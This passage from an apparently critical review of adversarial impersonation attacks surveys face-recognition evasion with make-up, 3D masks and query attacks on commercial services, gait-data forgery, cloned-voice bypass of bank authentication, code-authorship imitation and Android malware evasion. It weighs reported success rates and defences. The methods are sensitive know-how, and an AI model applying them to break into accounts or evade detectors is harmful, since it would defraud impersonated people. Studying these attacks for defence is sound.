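M is the number of colour values in the picture, so σ is a kind of average change on the 0 to 255 scale. Li and colleagues considered the noise easy to see when σ was above 2. This limit is approximate because they chose it by looking at examples and did not test it on observers.

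The required change varied a lot between attacker-victim pairs. The writer Michael Crichton could pass as one actor with σ = 0.88 but needed 2.26 to pass as another. In a table of 4 attackers and 10 victims, σ ranged from 1.23 to 5.96 and was at most 2 for 22 of the 40 pairs. It depended on the attacker as well as the victim, since one victim required 5.96 from one attacker and only 1.78 from another.

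Attackers' success rates varied just as much when the researchers tested them against everyone else in the dataset. With σ up to 2, the actress Abbie Cornish could impersonate 58% of the other people, the actor Aaron Yoo 17.7% and the composer A.R. Rahman 6.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because the dataset contains more white people than people of other races.

To estimate the average success rate, Li and colleagues drew 100 people at random, had each impersonate the 99 others, and repeated this with ten samples. The attack succeeded for 10.4% of pairs with σ up to 1.5, and for 39.9% with σ up to 2. This is consistent with Sharif's 100% success rate on the same network, because Sharif counted every success, while Li and colleagues counted only those within a limit on σ. Raising this rather arbitrary limit from 1.5 to 2 almost quadruples the success rate, which shows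 how sensitive such percentages are to the choice of limit.

The researchers next used 100 young white men as attackers and varied the victims. Against other young white men, the success rate with σ up to 1.5 was 25.65%, well above the overall average. With σ up to 2, it was around 40% against young white women and older white men, but 31.85% against young black men. Li and colleagues conclude that VGG-Face relies more on colour than on shape or texture. Because all the attackers here were young white men, the results can't show whether black victims are harder to impersonate in general or only for white attackers.

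The success rate fell most when one change had to work on several photos of the attacker. With σ up to 2, it dropped from 39.9% for one photo to 2.28% for two and 0.6% for three. For Crichton, the required σ rose from 1.75 to 3.60 and then to 7.89. Sharif's frames also had to work on many photos, but he could use strong colours inside the frames, while Li and colleagues had to keep the whole change faint. Apparently, a change that must work on a moving head rarely succeeds unless it is visible.

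This attacker has full knowledge of the network, as in Sharif's white-box experiments, and needs no photo of the victim. The victim only has to be the most probable name, with no threshold to pass. The attacker can also bypass the camera and insert image files directly. This makes it odd to require an invisible alteration, since someone who can insert a file at Anna's door could insert a photo of Anna. A faintly altered portrait of Mark is more useful where a person will compare the picture with Mark's face, for example when an official handles his application for an identity document.

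### Make-up, and attackers from outside the system

Sharif's attackers were all people the network could already recognize. He argued that this made the test harder, because the attack had to overturn a correct answer that the network gave with high confidence. But a real intruder is usually someone the system can't recognize, and An and colleagues designed their attack for that case. They also wanted to avoid accessories, which are not allowed in some settings, such as visa photos.

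Their method changes the style of the whole face, including eyebrows, eyeliner and skin tone. It uses a generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers w into a realistic face G(w). The attacker takes several photos of themselves in different poses and finds, for each one, a list w_i such that G(w_i) reproduces it. The program then searches for a single change d such that the face recognition network identifies every picture G(w_i + d) as the victim. Using the same d for all the photos is meant to produce the same make-up from every angle. A large d gives green skin or a face that no longer looks human, so the researchers limited each number in d according to how much the corresponding number in w normally varies.

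The researchers tested the make-up attack on six classifiers and four verification models, with 12 outsiders as attackers. When the attacker knew the classifier, the digital pictures succeeded in close to 100% of cases. Adding noise and rescaling the pictures to imitate a real camera lowered the rate on one classifier by only about 2 percentage points. However, the researchers had chosen each attacker's victims from the 20 people the classifier already rated most similar to the attacker. With victims from the whole list, the average success rate was about 44%, compared with about 51% for the researchers' version of the eyeglass attack. Make-up is less suspicious than the glasses, but it isn't more effective when the attacker can't choose a similar victim.

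Cosmetology students then applied the calculated make-up to an attacker, compared new photos with the digital version, and corrected the make-up until the two matched. In four photos from different angles, the 2,622-person network classified the attacker as the victim with probabilities between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers also collected new photos of the victim for comparison. A probability threshold of about 0.59 would have rejected 40% of these but accepted all four photos of the attacker.

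An and colleagues also uploaded about 2,000 photos of eight people to Clarifai, a commercial service that trains classifiers for its customers, and searched for the make-up by querying the resulting classifier. For both victims they show, the victim's score was above 0.9 in photos of made-up attackers, compared with at most 0.23 without make-up. The researchers had built this eight-person classifier themselves, and it was probably an easier target than a company's system with thousands of employees. In total, the paper shows 16 successful photos of made-up attackers, four for each of four victims, but it gives no overall physical success rate.

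An attacker needs a photo of the victim to fool a verification model, but not to fool a known classifier. In the physical version of the attack, a camera captures the attacker's face, and a person may also be watching. In an online survey of 240 people, far more found the eyeglasses noticeable than the make-up. In another test, no participant mistook the altered face for the victim's, so a guard who knows the victim would still see that the attacker is someone else.

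An and colleagues also repeated part of the digital experiment by skin colour, with eight random victims in each group. Dark-skinned attackers succeeded against 98.44% of dark-skinned victims and 53.98% of light-skinned ones. For light-skinned attackers, the rates were 59.38% and 62.5%, respectively. The researchers cite an estimate that only 5% of the people in the training data had dark skin, which would give the network few examples for learning to tell them apart. This helps answer the question that Li and colleagues' experiment left open. People from a poorly represented group may be fairly safe from attackers outside that group but unusually exposed to attackers within it. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were so few victims.

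### Transfer to a network the attacker has never seen

All of these attackers either had the network or could query it. An attacker with neither has to rely on transfer from substitute networks, called surrogates. A change that exploits a peculiarity of one network will probably fail elsewhere, so attackers often use several surrogates and maximise the average score:

(s₁(x + d, t) + s₂(x + d, t) + … + s_K(x + d, t)) / K

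Here s_k is the score on surrogate k. The victim's embedding differs between networks, so the attacker computes it separately on each surrogate from a photo of the victim. A change that raises all K scores is more likely to depend on features that face networks share. An and colleagues attacked verification models in this way, using three of their four models as surrogates for the remaining one. The attacker no longer needs access to the target model but now needs a photo of the victim.

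Kilany and Mahfouz write that adversarial examples made for one model are highly likely to mislead others. But the resulting errors are often not the ones an impersonator needs, as Sabour and colleagues found for object classifiers. Li and colleagues took 10,000 pictures that had succeeded against VGG-Face and tested them on AlexNet, which they had adapted to the same people. AlexNet misidentified most of them, but never as the victim. Li and colleagues therefore propose using a second network as a check.

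This result probably makes transfer look harder than it is. The program stopped as soon as VGG-Face classified the picture as the victim, so each picture barely fooled the network it was made for. An attacker targeting an unknown network would continue past that point and use more than one surrogate.

Other experiments show much better transfer under easier conditions. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) includes results for an earlier method, LGC, on four face networks that share an architecture but differ in their training objective. Impersonation pictures made on the ArcFace version succeeded on the other three in 75.03%, 81.83% and 99.87% of cases. On the network with the lowest rate, pictures that only had to prevent recognition succeeded in 97.30% of cases. Passing as a chosen person can therefore be considerably harder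 than avoiding recognition, even between networks this similar. An attacker rarely knows that a commercial system uses the same architecture as the surrogate.

Recent papers still treat transfer between models as an unsolved problem for attackers. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which presents an attack based on image generators, says that consistently high success across models remains difficult to achieve. *Face De-Identification* calls transfer to unknown commercial systems without querying them a central challenge.

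*Flux-Guard* (2026) tested altered portraits on two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun, and reports high average confidence that the portrait showed the target. Readers can't tell from an average how many pictures would pass a given threshold. If half of them scored 95 and half scored 55, the average would be 75, and half would fail at a threshold of 80. An and colleagues' test on Face++ is more informative because they plotted the success rate at every threshold.

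*AdvFaceGAN* addresses another weakness of transferred pictures: they may stop resembling the attacker. It gives up a little similarity to the victim for a large gain in similarity to the attacker, so that one picture can match both people. The paper reports better success than earlier methods on several unseen models and three commercial services. This would matter for a document photo, which has to pass as Mark at the counter and as Anna in the database.

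*Breaking High Confidence* (2026) reports more than 92% success against Amazon's face comparison service at a confidence threshold of 99, the setting recommended for law enforcement. The attack makes 100 queries per victim and receives the confidence score after each one, so the result isn't evidence that images made without this feedback would fool a service.

### Whether the attacks work outside the laboratory

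The eyeglass and make-up experiments show that impersonation attacks can work outside purely digital tests, because people stood in front of real cameras and networks identified them as a chosen victim. However, these successes come from a handful of people, mostly in good conditions, on networks that the researchers knew or had set up themselves. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) also notes that make-up attacks have proven difficult to carry over to real-world settings.

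Several recent physical tests don't settle the matter because they measured failures to recognise the right person rather than impersonation. At Anna's door, such failures would keep Mark out. In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), five volunteers held a phone showing a calculated pattern near their mouths, and a commercial camera failed to verify them. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that a printed patch worn on the face fooled both the network it was made for and another one.

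Attacks that shape a whole surface provide better evidence. Yang (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, argues that wearable objects are a more feasible way to test working systems than edited image files. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes one such attack, AT3D, which adjusts the shape and texture of a 3D face model to produce a printable, wearable object. It transfers better to unknown networks and can also get past anti-spoofing checks. According to *Face De-Identification*, such 3D objects evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems in physical tests. Because "evaded" can mean several things, this list alone doesn't show how often a wearer passed as a chosen victim.

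Of the attacks in this group, the 3D objects come closest to what Mark would need, because they deal with an unknown network, a real camera and an anti-spoofing check at once. However, a guard may overlook odd frames or heavy eyeliner, but is much more likely to stop a man wearing a printed object over part of his face.

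## Experiments in which the attacker can only query the system

An attacker without a copy of the network can't calculate its gradients, but may still be able to submit inputs and learn from the replies. The attacker can tell how close a failed attempt came if the reply includes a score, but not if it gives only the decision. Garcia-Ceja and colleagues tried both kinds of reply with their classifier that recognises 55 people from a day of wrist movement.

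### Evolving a day of someone else's movement

The data came from a public depression research dataset whose participants each wore a motion-sensing watch for about 20 days. The researchers trained the classifier on half of the 1,089 recorded days, or about ten days per person.

The classifier was a random forest of 500 decision trees. A forest's score for a name is normally the share of trees that vote for it. These votes change in jumps, so a tiny change in one hour's activity usually leaves the score unchanged, and the score gives no useful gradient. A genetic search doesn't need a gradient, because it only requires knowing which of two candidates scored higher.

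The search for one victim begins with a population of random days, each a list of 24 random numbers representing average activity in each hour. The program submits every day to the classifier and uses the classifier's confidence that the day belongs to the victim as its fitness. It then creates a new generation through selection, which gives days with higher fitness a better chance of becoming parents. Crossover joins part of one parent to part of another, and mutation occasionally changes a number at random. A few of the best days carry over unchanged. The program submits the new generation and repeats the process until it reaches 1,500 generations or has gone 100 generations without improvement. The best day in the last generation is the impersonator example.

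Suppose the victim gets up at five. A random day with activity at five and six will get a few more votes than the other days, so the search is likely to keep its early morning. A later crossover may combine that morning with an evening like the victim's.

Garcia-Ceja and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the classifier identified the victim with a confidence of at least 0.20. An even spread over 55 names would give only 0.018, but reaching 0.20 still requires only about 100 of the 500 trees to vote for the victim. The third column follows from the paper's formula for the number of queries, which is the population size times the number of generations.

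| Population size | Average generations | Average queries per victim | Average time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 841 | 8,410 | 30 seconds | 76.3% |
| 20 | 922 | 18,440 | 53 seconds | 91.0% |
| 50 | 1,019 | 50,950 | 116 seconds | 94.5% |

With a population of 50, the limit of 1,500 generations allows 75,000 queries, and the average run used about two thirds of them. Raising the population from 20 to 50 almost tripled the number of queries, but the attack succeeded against only two more victims, for a total of 52 out of 55. It succeeded against the other three when the researchers raised the population to 100 and the limit to 2,000 generations, which allows up to 200,000 queries.

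These averages probably overstate the number of queries a successful attack needs. The program continued to optimize the score after it had passed 0.20, and a run with a population of 50 that stopped early had made its last 5,000 queries without any improvement.

### How much the 94.5% proves

The classifier recognised only 63% of genuine days, so it accepted the imitations more often than the real behaviour they imitated. A genuine day may include a late party or a fever, while the search keeps whatever the classifier has learned to associate with the victim. The low recognition rate also means that the classifier was a weak target. It had about ten days of data from which to learn each person, and most of the participants had similar routines. The experiment can't show how well the search would work against a classifier that recognises 99% of days. An operator could raise the threshold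 above 0.20, but with a classifier this inaccurate, that would probably reject even more genuine users.

The attacker also submitted lists of numbers directly. Each query would take a day through a real watch, so 50,950 queries would take about 140 years. The attack therefore needs a way to inject data behind the sensor or an interface that accepts finished profiles.

To test transfer, the researchers trained other types of classifier on the same data and gave them the 52 successful examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new day the name attached to the most similar training day, accepted 96%. Two simple statistical classifiers accepted 61.5% and 57.7%, a neural network 11.5%, and a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes, 2%. Without the 0.20 requirement, the neural network accepted 23% and the support vector machine 33%, so part of their apparent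 resistance came from spreading their confidence over many names. These results are close to a best case for the attacker, who would rarely find a second system trained on the same records.

The nearest-neighbour result is also the best evidence that the imitations resembled their victims. For 50 of the 52 examples, the most similar real day in the training data belonged to the victim. Garcia-Ceja and colleagues give the example of one user whose imitation followed the user's average day but had higher peaks. From the imitation, they guessed that the user woke at around six and went to bed at around midnight, although the dataset has no sleeping times to confirm this. In contrast, the random vectors that Zhao and colleagues got accepted looked nothing like the victims' data. A search that keeps raising the score seems to end much closer to the victim's real data, so a successful attack may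 also reveal the victim's habits.

### Withholding the scores

Garcia-Ceja and colleagues then repeated the search with a population of 50 against the same forest, but had it return only a yes or no instead of a score. The success rate fell from 94.5% to 1.8%, or one victim out of 55, even though the searches ran for the full 1,500 generations. When the forest rejects every candidate, selection has no basis for favoring one over another, so the population drifts at random. The researchers conclude that withholding the scores is a very efficient countermeasure.

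That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment shows only that withholding scores stops a genetic search that starts from random numbers. A day made of 24 random numbers is as likely to be busy at four in the morning as at noon, unlike most people's real days. An attacker could instead submit real days recorded from other people, without seeing any scores. If the forest's errors were spread evenly, it would attribute about 0.7% of such days to any given victim. On that assumption, and with no minimum score, the chance that at least one of 500 ordinary days passes is 1 − 0.993^500, or about 97%.

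A search that relies only on a system's yes-or-no decisions becomes practical once the attacker has one accepted sample to start from. With faces, a photo of the victim is often enough. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*.

Suppose Mark wants a picture that looks like him but passes as Anna. The program starts with Anna's photo, which the system accepts. At each step it adds some random noise and shifts the picture slightly towards Mark's portrait. If the system still accepts the picture as Anna and the picture is closer to Mark's portrait than before, the program keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another.

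The pull towards Mark's portrait is essential because, in a space with 37,632 dimensions, one for each number in the picture, a purely random step almost never brings the picture closer to a chosen point. Dong and colleagues also made the program search on a coarser grid of 6,075 numbers and favour the kinds of change that had worked before.

The attack was tested on 500 pairs of different people. The table gives the results for the face network ArcFace, converted to Li and colleagues' measure of the average change on the 0 to 255 scale. The last column shows the results for an earlier decision-only method based on a random walk.

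| Queries | Change with Dong and colleagues' method | Change with the earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Li and colleagues roughly estimated that changes become easy to see at about 2. By that estimate, the newer method needs between 5,000 and 10,000 queries to hide Anna's face in Mark's portrait.

The system had already accepted Anna's photo, so all of those queries were used for the disguise. The attack shows that hiding a system's scores doesn't make it safe from attackers who already have an input it accepts. It doesn't help an attacker who knows nothing about the victim.

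Dong and colleagues also attacked a commercial face comparison service run by the Chinese company Tencent. The service returned scores, but they reduced each one to a yes if it was above 90 and a no otherwise. For ten pairs of people, with at most 10,000 queries each, the average change to the image was about 13, compared with about 33 for two earlier methods. A change of about 13 is far more visible than the 1.6 they achieved on ArcFace with 10,000 queries, so results on open models may overstate how well the attack works.

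Attackers who lack an accepted sample can try to find one. Research on model inversion, which tries to reconstruct the faces a classifier was trained on, addresses this problem because a reconstruction that the classifier labels as the victim can also serve as an impersonator example. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) presents the first such attack that uses only the classifier's labels, and reports results comparable to the best white-box attacks. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, did more than 15% better by using the labels to train surrogate models and then attacking those with full knowledge of them.

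But these methods need many more queries when a classifier recognizes many people. *From Head to Tail* (2025) explains that label-only attacks need at least one sample that the classifier assigns to the target to start. Finding one is feasible with up to about 1,000 people. In a larger system, more than half of the identities still had no such sample after 40,000 were tried, and existing methods use millions of queries. Hiding the scores can therefore greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs without making it impossible.

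*Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) found that rounding the scores that the system returns did not stop an evolutionary search. Such a search can still make progress as long as some improvements are large enough to change the rounded score.

### What queries cost on current services

Commercial services limit how fast a customer can send queries. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Microsoft's Azure Face allows paying customers 10 queries per second by default and free users 20 per minute, while commercial plans for Face++ start at about 3 per second. At these rates, the 50,950 queries of the average actigraphy attack would take about 85 minutes on a paid Azure account, 42 hours on a free one and 5 hours on Face++. Amazon charges $0.001 per face comparison, so that many queries would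 cost about $51.

A limit on failed logins is a much more effective defense than the price or the waiting time, neither of which would deter a serious attacker. If an account allowed five attempts a day, 50,950 queries would take almost 28 years, and even the 10,000 queries of Dong and colleagues' attack would take more than five years.

Recent attacks need far fewer queries if they can see the scores. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) submitted a single batch of 100 faces per victim, then generated a face that Amazon's service matched to the victim more than 93% of the time at its default threshold of 80. They chose all 100 faces in advance, so the queries don't show the gradual improvement that a monitoring system might look for. But at a threshold of 99, at most 13.7% of the generated faces passed. *Breaking High Confidence* raised this to 92.8%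 on one dataset and 96.87% on another with the same number of queries.

These attacks get more out of each score. A genetic search uses scores only to rank its candidates, whereas *Breaking High Confidence* treats each one as a measurement of the victim's template. If x_i is one of the query faces and m(t) is the template, both scaled to length 1, then

s_i ≈ e(x_i) · m(t)

The attacker doesn't know Amazon's embeddings, but well-trained face networks arrange faces in similar patterns, so embeddings from an open-source network can stand in for e(x_i). The attacker also has to convert Amazon's confidence scores into approximate cosines. Each query then gives one linear equation that narrows down the unknown template.

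A hundred equations can't determine all 512 numbers in a typical template, so the researchers chose query faces that lie along the 100 directions in which faces differ most. In a test that removed the other sources of error, the estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the true templates, and more than 97% of them passed a threshold at which one in a million pairs of strangers match. A second network turns the estimate into a picture of a face, which often doesn't look like the victim to a human.

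At thresholds of 80 and 90, the success rate against Amazon's service approached 100% after 60 queries. At 99, it stayed low at first and rose sharply after about 50 queries. The queries cost about $0.10 per victim, plus a one-time $0.10 for preparation. Earlier attacks had used between 4,000 and 300,000 queries. Those that the researchers limited to 100 succeeded only about 1% of the time, even at a more lenient threshold.

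The low-query attack needs 100 scores against the victim's enrolled face, but a bank customer who logs in with a selfie would normally learn only whether the login succeeded. *Breaking High Confidence* acknowledges that hiding the scores is the obvious defence, but points out that developers and other insiders may still see the raw replies. The researchers also tested a defence that leaves the scores in place but uses a face network whose embeddings are arranged differently from those of open-source networks, so the attacker's equations are wrong. At the one-in-a-million threshold, the attack succeeded against this network 0.13% of the time, compared with 85% to 89% for two similar networks without the defence.

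Paik and colleagues tailored master faces to Amazon's service using scores they bought from Amazon for about $100, so hiding the scores at the login screen doesn't stop this attack either. With 30 attempts, at a threshold where 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers match, the faces matched 0.82% of the images in one dataset, compared with 0.29% for 30 random faces. The attack is much weaker than one that gets scores for the victim. Paik and colleagues suggest that suppliers could add random noise to the scores they sell. They think errors in converting Amazon's scores into cosines already explain why their attack worked less well there than on open-source networks.

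## Experiments with voice, program code, malware and network traffic

In the attacks on faces and wrist movement, the imitation only had to receive the label the attacker wanted. A cloned voice also has to speak the words a bank asks for, a rewritten program has to produce the same results as the original, and disguised malware has to remain harmful. These requirements rule out many inputs that a classifier would accept.

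### Changing features and changing real objects

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain the difficulty by separating the problem space from the feature space. The problem space contains real objects, such as programs and sound recordings. The feature space contains the lists of numbers that a classifier computes from them. If φ(z) is the list for an object z, the attacker can look for a change d that makes φ(z) + d pass. But the attacker then also needs a working object z′ with

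φ(z′) = φ(z) + d

With images, this second step is fairly easy. An attacker can set every pixel independently and can follow the gradient from the network's output back to the pixels. Program code has no such gradient, and sometimes no program can have the combination of features the attacker wants. *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification* (Meng, Miller and Jha, 2018) gives an example from compiled programs. One feature may count how often instruction A appears, and another how often A appears directly before B. A calculation that treats the two as independent may produce a target of three As but five pairs of A and B, which no program can contain.

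The actigraphy attack stopped at the first step, since Garcia-Ceja and colleagues submitted lists of numbers directly.

According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an attacker who works with real objects faces four constraints. The attacker needs a way to alter the object automatically. The altered object must still do what it did before, and it must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive any routine processing before classification, such as filtering noise from audio or removing unused code from a program.

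Meeting these constraints usually changes more than the attacker intended. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the finished object has the features φ(z) + d + η. In a made-up example from network traffic, malware sends ten packets of 100 bytes, and a detector classifies an average of 500 bytes as normal. The malware can't shrink the data it has to send, but it can add eight dummy packets of 1,000 bytes, which raises the average to 500. This also raises the number of packets from 10 to 18 and the total from 1,000 to 9,000 bytes, and the detector may flag either change. Pierazzi and colleagues list several earlier attacks on network intrusion detectors, but their detailed comparison of 11 attacks covers images, sound, text, documents and software, not traffic.

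They also prove that a working imitation can exist only if some permitted list of features would pass. The reverse doesn't hold, because there may be no way to build an object with those features. An experiment that finds such features without building the object therefore shows only that an attack might be possible.

### Cloned speech that has to contain the right words

Speaker verification works much like the face check at Anna's door, but the template is a voiceprint, which her bank computes from recordings of her speech. The voiceprint reflects the shape of her vocal tract and habits such as accent and rhythm.

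Mark can play back a recording of Anna if the bank asks for the same phrase every time, but he is unlikely to have a recording of the right words if it asks for a new random phrase on each call. He could instead try to mimic her voice, which is what speech researchers usually mean by "impersonation". Kassis and Hengartner (2021), in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, don't consider this a realistic threat, because mimics exaggerate the traits that listeners notice and miss the finer acoustic features that the software measures.

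Cloned speech is more dangerous. Speech synthesis turns text into speech in Anna's voice, while voice conversion turns Mark's own speech into hers and keeps the words. In 2023, Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, tested clones against systems that accept a recording x only if it passes three checks:

speaker(x, Anna) AND human(x) AND words(x, phrase)

The first check compares the voice with Anna's voiceprint, and the second looks for signs of synthetic speech. The third transcribes the recording and compares the text with the requested phrase.

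The attacker in this study learns only whether the system accepts or rejects each recording, gets a few attempts before a lockout, and must answer within seconds. The attacker has about 15 minutes of the victim's speech and feeds the audio directly into the banking app or the phone call, which makes this an injection attack.

Kassis and Hengartner expected good clones to pass the voiceprint check, so they focused on the check for synthetic speech. They suspected that detectors rely on a few simple differences between human and machine speech, such as room echo and the sound of the silence between words. Their program took four seconds on average to disguise these differences in a finished clone, with changes small enough to preserve the voice and the words.

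The tests covered 14 published detectors of synthetic speech, five speaker verification systems (including a commercial one from Amazon), and speech-to-text services from Google and Microsoft. The attack's highest success rate against all three types of check together was 99% within six attempts. According to the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, the attack on Amazon's system succeeded 10% of the time in a single four-second attempt and more than 40% of the time in under 30 seconds.

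These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a 10% chance per attempt becomes 47% over six, which fits the Amazon result, since six four-second attempts take 24 seconds. A 99% success rate over six attempts requires only about 54% per attempt, and would fall to 90% if a bank allowed only three. In practice, attempts may not be independent, because a system that rejects one clone of Anna's voice may reject the next for the same reason.

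The experiment doesn't show how well commercial detectors would have done, because Amazon's system did not check for synthetic speech at the time and the suppliers that Kassis and Hengartner contacted never replied. The researchers also report that the attack still worked over a phone line, but they tested this on only eight of the 14 detectors because the others performed too poorly on phone audio.

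The attack also started from good clones. The researchers listened to a few thousand recordings from a public dataset and kept 474 convincing ones, in the voices of 48 people. They assumed that these contained the right words, and counted an altered clone as passing the third check if its transcript matched the original clone's. The success rates therefore leave out cases in which an attacker's cloning software garbles the requested phrase or produces a poor likeness.

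Kassis and Hengartner reached different conclusions about transfer in their two papers. In 2021, they calculated their changes on substitute systems and reported that up to 93.57% of attacks succeeded on systems they treated as unknown. In 2023, they concluded that transfer was not a viable way to attack detectors of synthetic speech. The 2021 figure was a maximum, and it now looks like weak evidence of whether an attack would work on a bank's system that the attacker has never seen.

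Both papers are also old for this field. The clones in the 2023 experiment came from software available in 2019, and 13 of the 14 detectors were available by October 2021. Researchers are still attacking this combination of checks. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025), for example, presents a black-box attack on voice authentication and anti-spoofing systems. But to estimate the current risk, someone with no attack or detector of their own to promote would need to test current clones against current commercial systems.

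### Programs rewritten in someone else's style

Programmers have habits that can identify them, such as preferring a certain kind of loop or reusing variable names across programs. Authorship attribution software learns these habits from code whose authors are known. Investigators could use it to find out who wrote a piece of malware, which gives the malware's author a reason to imitate an innocent programmer's style.

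Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) automated this kind of imitation in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*. They collected 1,632 programs by 204 people who had all solved the same eight problems in a programming contest. They then rebuilt two published attribution methods. The one based on a random forest identified the right author for 90.4% of programs, and the one based on a neural network did so for 88.4%.

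The attacker can submit code and see a score for every possible author, but knows nothing else about the method. The attack program can make 36 kinds of change, such as replacing one type of loop with another, renaming variables or printing results with a different command. A single change often has no effect on the score, so a search that looks only one step ahead gets stuck. Quiring and colleagues therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to plan several moves ahead. The search tries sequences of up to five changes and records the resulting scores. It then makes the first change in the most promising sequence and searches again from there.

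In one example, four changes to the attacker's code were enough to impersonate the victim. The victim preferred while loops, an older printing command and custom names for data types, so the program introduced all three and moved one variable declaration. The program did this without seeing the victim's own solution to that problem.

For the main test, the researchers picked 20 programmers at random and tried to pass off each one's code as the work of each of the other 19. An attempt succeeded if the method named the impersonated programmer as the author.

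| What the attacker had | Success against the random forest | Success against the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and two files of the victim's code | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Scores only | 71.2% | 69.1% |

Garcia-Ceja and colleagues cite this work with a success rate of 81.3%. That is the highest of the four success rates, and it applies only to the neural network when the attacker has samples of the victim's code. Without samples, the neural network was the harder of the two classifiers to fool, because it relied on words in the code, such as variable names, which are easy to copy from a sample but hard to guess.

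In another test, the attacker couldn't query the target and had to use a substitute model trained on different files written by the same people. The success rate against the random forest fell from 77.3% in the main test to 52%. The drop isn't due only to the lack of access to the target's scores, because both models also had fewer training files than in the main test, which by itself made the attack harder.

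Every rewritten program gave the same output as its original on the contest's test file, but this doesn't guarantee that they behave the same on all inputs. For instance, one kind of change stores text in a space of fixed size, which would be too small for a very long text.

The changes were also hard to spot. Most affected no more than ten lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Quiring and colleagues gave 15 students and professionals six programs each and asked which ones had been modified. The participants were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but 90 answers are too few to show whether people can detect the changes slightly better than chance or the participants were lucky.

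### Hiding the author of a compiled program

Before a program runs, a compiler usually translates it into machine instructions. The compiled program is harder to alter than source code, because changing a single bit can make it crash. Meng and colleagues attacked a method that identifies who wrote a compiled program. They measured separately how often they could hide the real author and how often they could get the program attributed to a chosen victim.

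The attacker knows everything about the method and has its training data, including programs by the victim. The method uses a random forest, which has no useful gradient, so the researchers trained a neural network on the same data and used it to calculate the changes. They then altered the program to match, for example by inserting function calls that other authors often use. The table shows how the results depended on the number of candidate authors.

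| Possible authors | Accuracy without an attack | Attacks that hid the author | Attacks that imitated a chosen author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| 15 | 100% | 93% | 51% |
| 30 | 89% | 98% | 47% |
| 50 | 86% | 100% | 31% |
| 100 | 82% | 100% | 14% |

A larger group makes it easier for an attacker to be mistaken for someone else but harder to pass as one particular person. Meng and colleagues report average success rates of 96% for avoiding identification and 46% for impersonation. The second average is not very informative because it depends on which group sizes they tested. An attacker who wanted to blame one particular person out of 100 would usually have failed.

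About a third of the failed impersonations would have required changes to features that the researchers couldn't alter, such as those describing the program's control flow. In the rest, the search couldn't find a set of features that the classifier would attribute to the victim and that also corresponded to a real program. These failures are examples of the problem that Pierazzi and colleagues describe, and an attack that only had to produce feature values might have avoided many of them.

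Quiring and colleagues succeeded against more than three quarters of their targets with 204 possible authors, but their higher success rate doesn't show that compiled code protects against impersonation. The two groups used different search methods, and Meng and colleagues could alter only some of the features. A better set of changes might narrow the gap.

Meng and colleagues also found that one of the method's useful features was a piece of text left over from the name of a source file, "paladin8.cpp", which contained the author's username. The software had misread this text as a machine instruction. Such a feature is unreliable because an attacker can overwrite the leftover text without affecting how the program runs, and an investigator would rarely find any in real malware.

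The researchers designed every change to preserve the program's behaviour, but they don't report running the altered programs to check. Their success rates measure only how often the method attributed a program to the author being imitated.

### Malware that borrows benign code

In a mimicry attack on a malware detector, the attacker imitates a class of software instead of a person. Quiring and colleagues point to work on malicious PDF files by Šrndić and Laskov in 2014 and by Xu and colleagues in 2016 as early cases in which the altered file had to remain usable. As Pierazzi and colleagues describe it, the 2016 attack used a genetic search to add and remove parts of a file. Xu and colleagues then opened the altered files in an isolated test environment to confirm that the malicious network activity still occurred. They found that the detectors relied heavily on whether a file contained fonts,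 which is a poor sign of whether it is malicious.

Pierazzi and colleagues criticise several later attacks because routine processing would undo them. One made an Android app request extra permissions that it never used. Another added meaningless bytes to the end of Windows programs, and a third inserted function calls that did nothing. The malware kept working in each case, but a defender could strip out the additions before running the detector on the file.

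Their own attack copies complete pieces of code from benign Android apps into malicious ones. The copied code never runs, so the malware behaves as before, and the researchers hide this from programs that remove unused code. Each piece must be copied with the code it depends on, some of which may look malicious to the detector. The attack program therefore estimates these side effects in advance and discards pieces that would make detection more likely overall.

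The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 to train and test two detectors. DREBIN, which checks an app's files for features such as permissions and web addresses, caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, or 90%. A hardened version relies more evenly on many features, so an attacker has to change more of them. Even without an attack, it caught only 4,108 of the malicious apps, or 69%.

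Pierazzi and colleagues tried to disguise every malicious app that the two detectors had caught, and report a 100% success rate against both. Generating an app took a few minutes on average. But the rate excludes apps on which the copying software crashed, so a real attacker would succeed less often. The attacker also had full knowledge of the detector and its training data. The researchers installed and started each altered app on a simulated phone. This shows that the apps still ran, but they may have lost some of their malicious functions.

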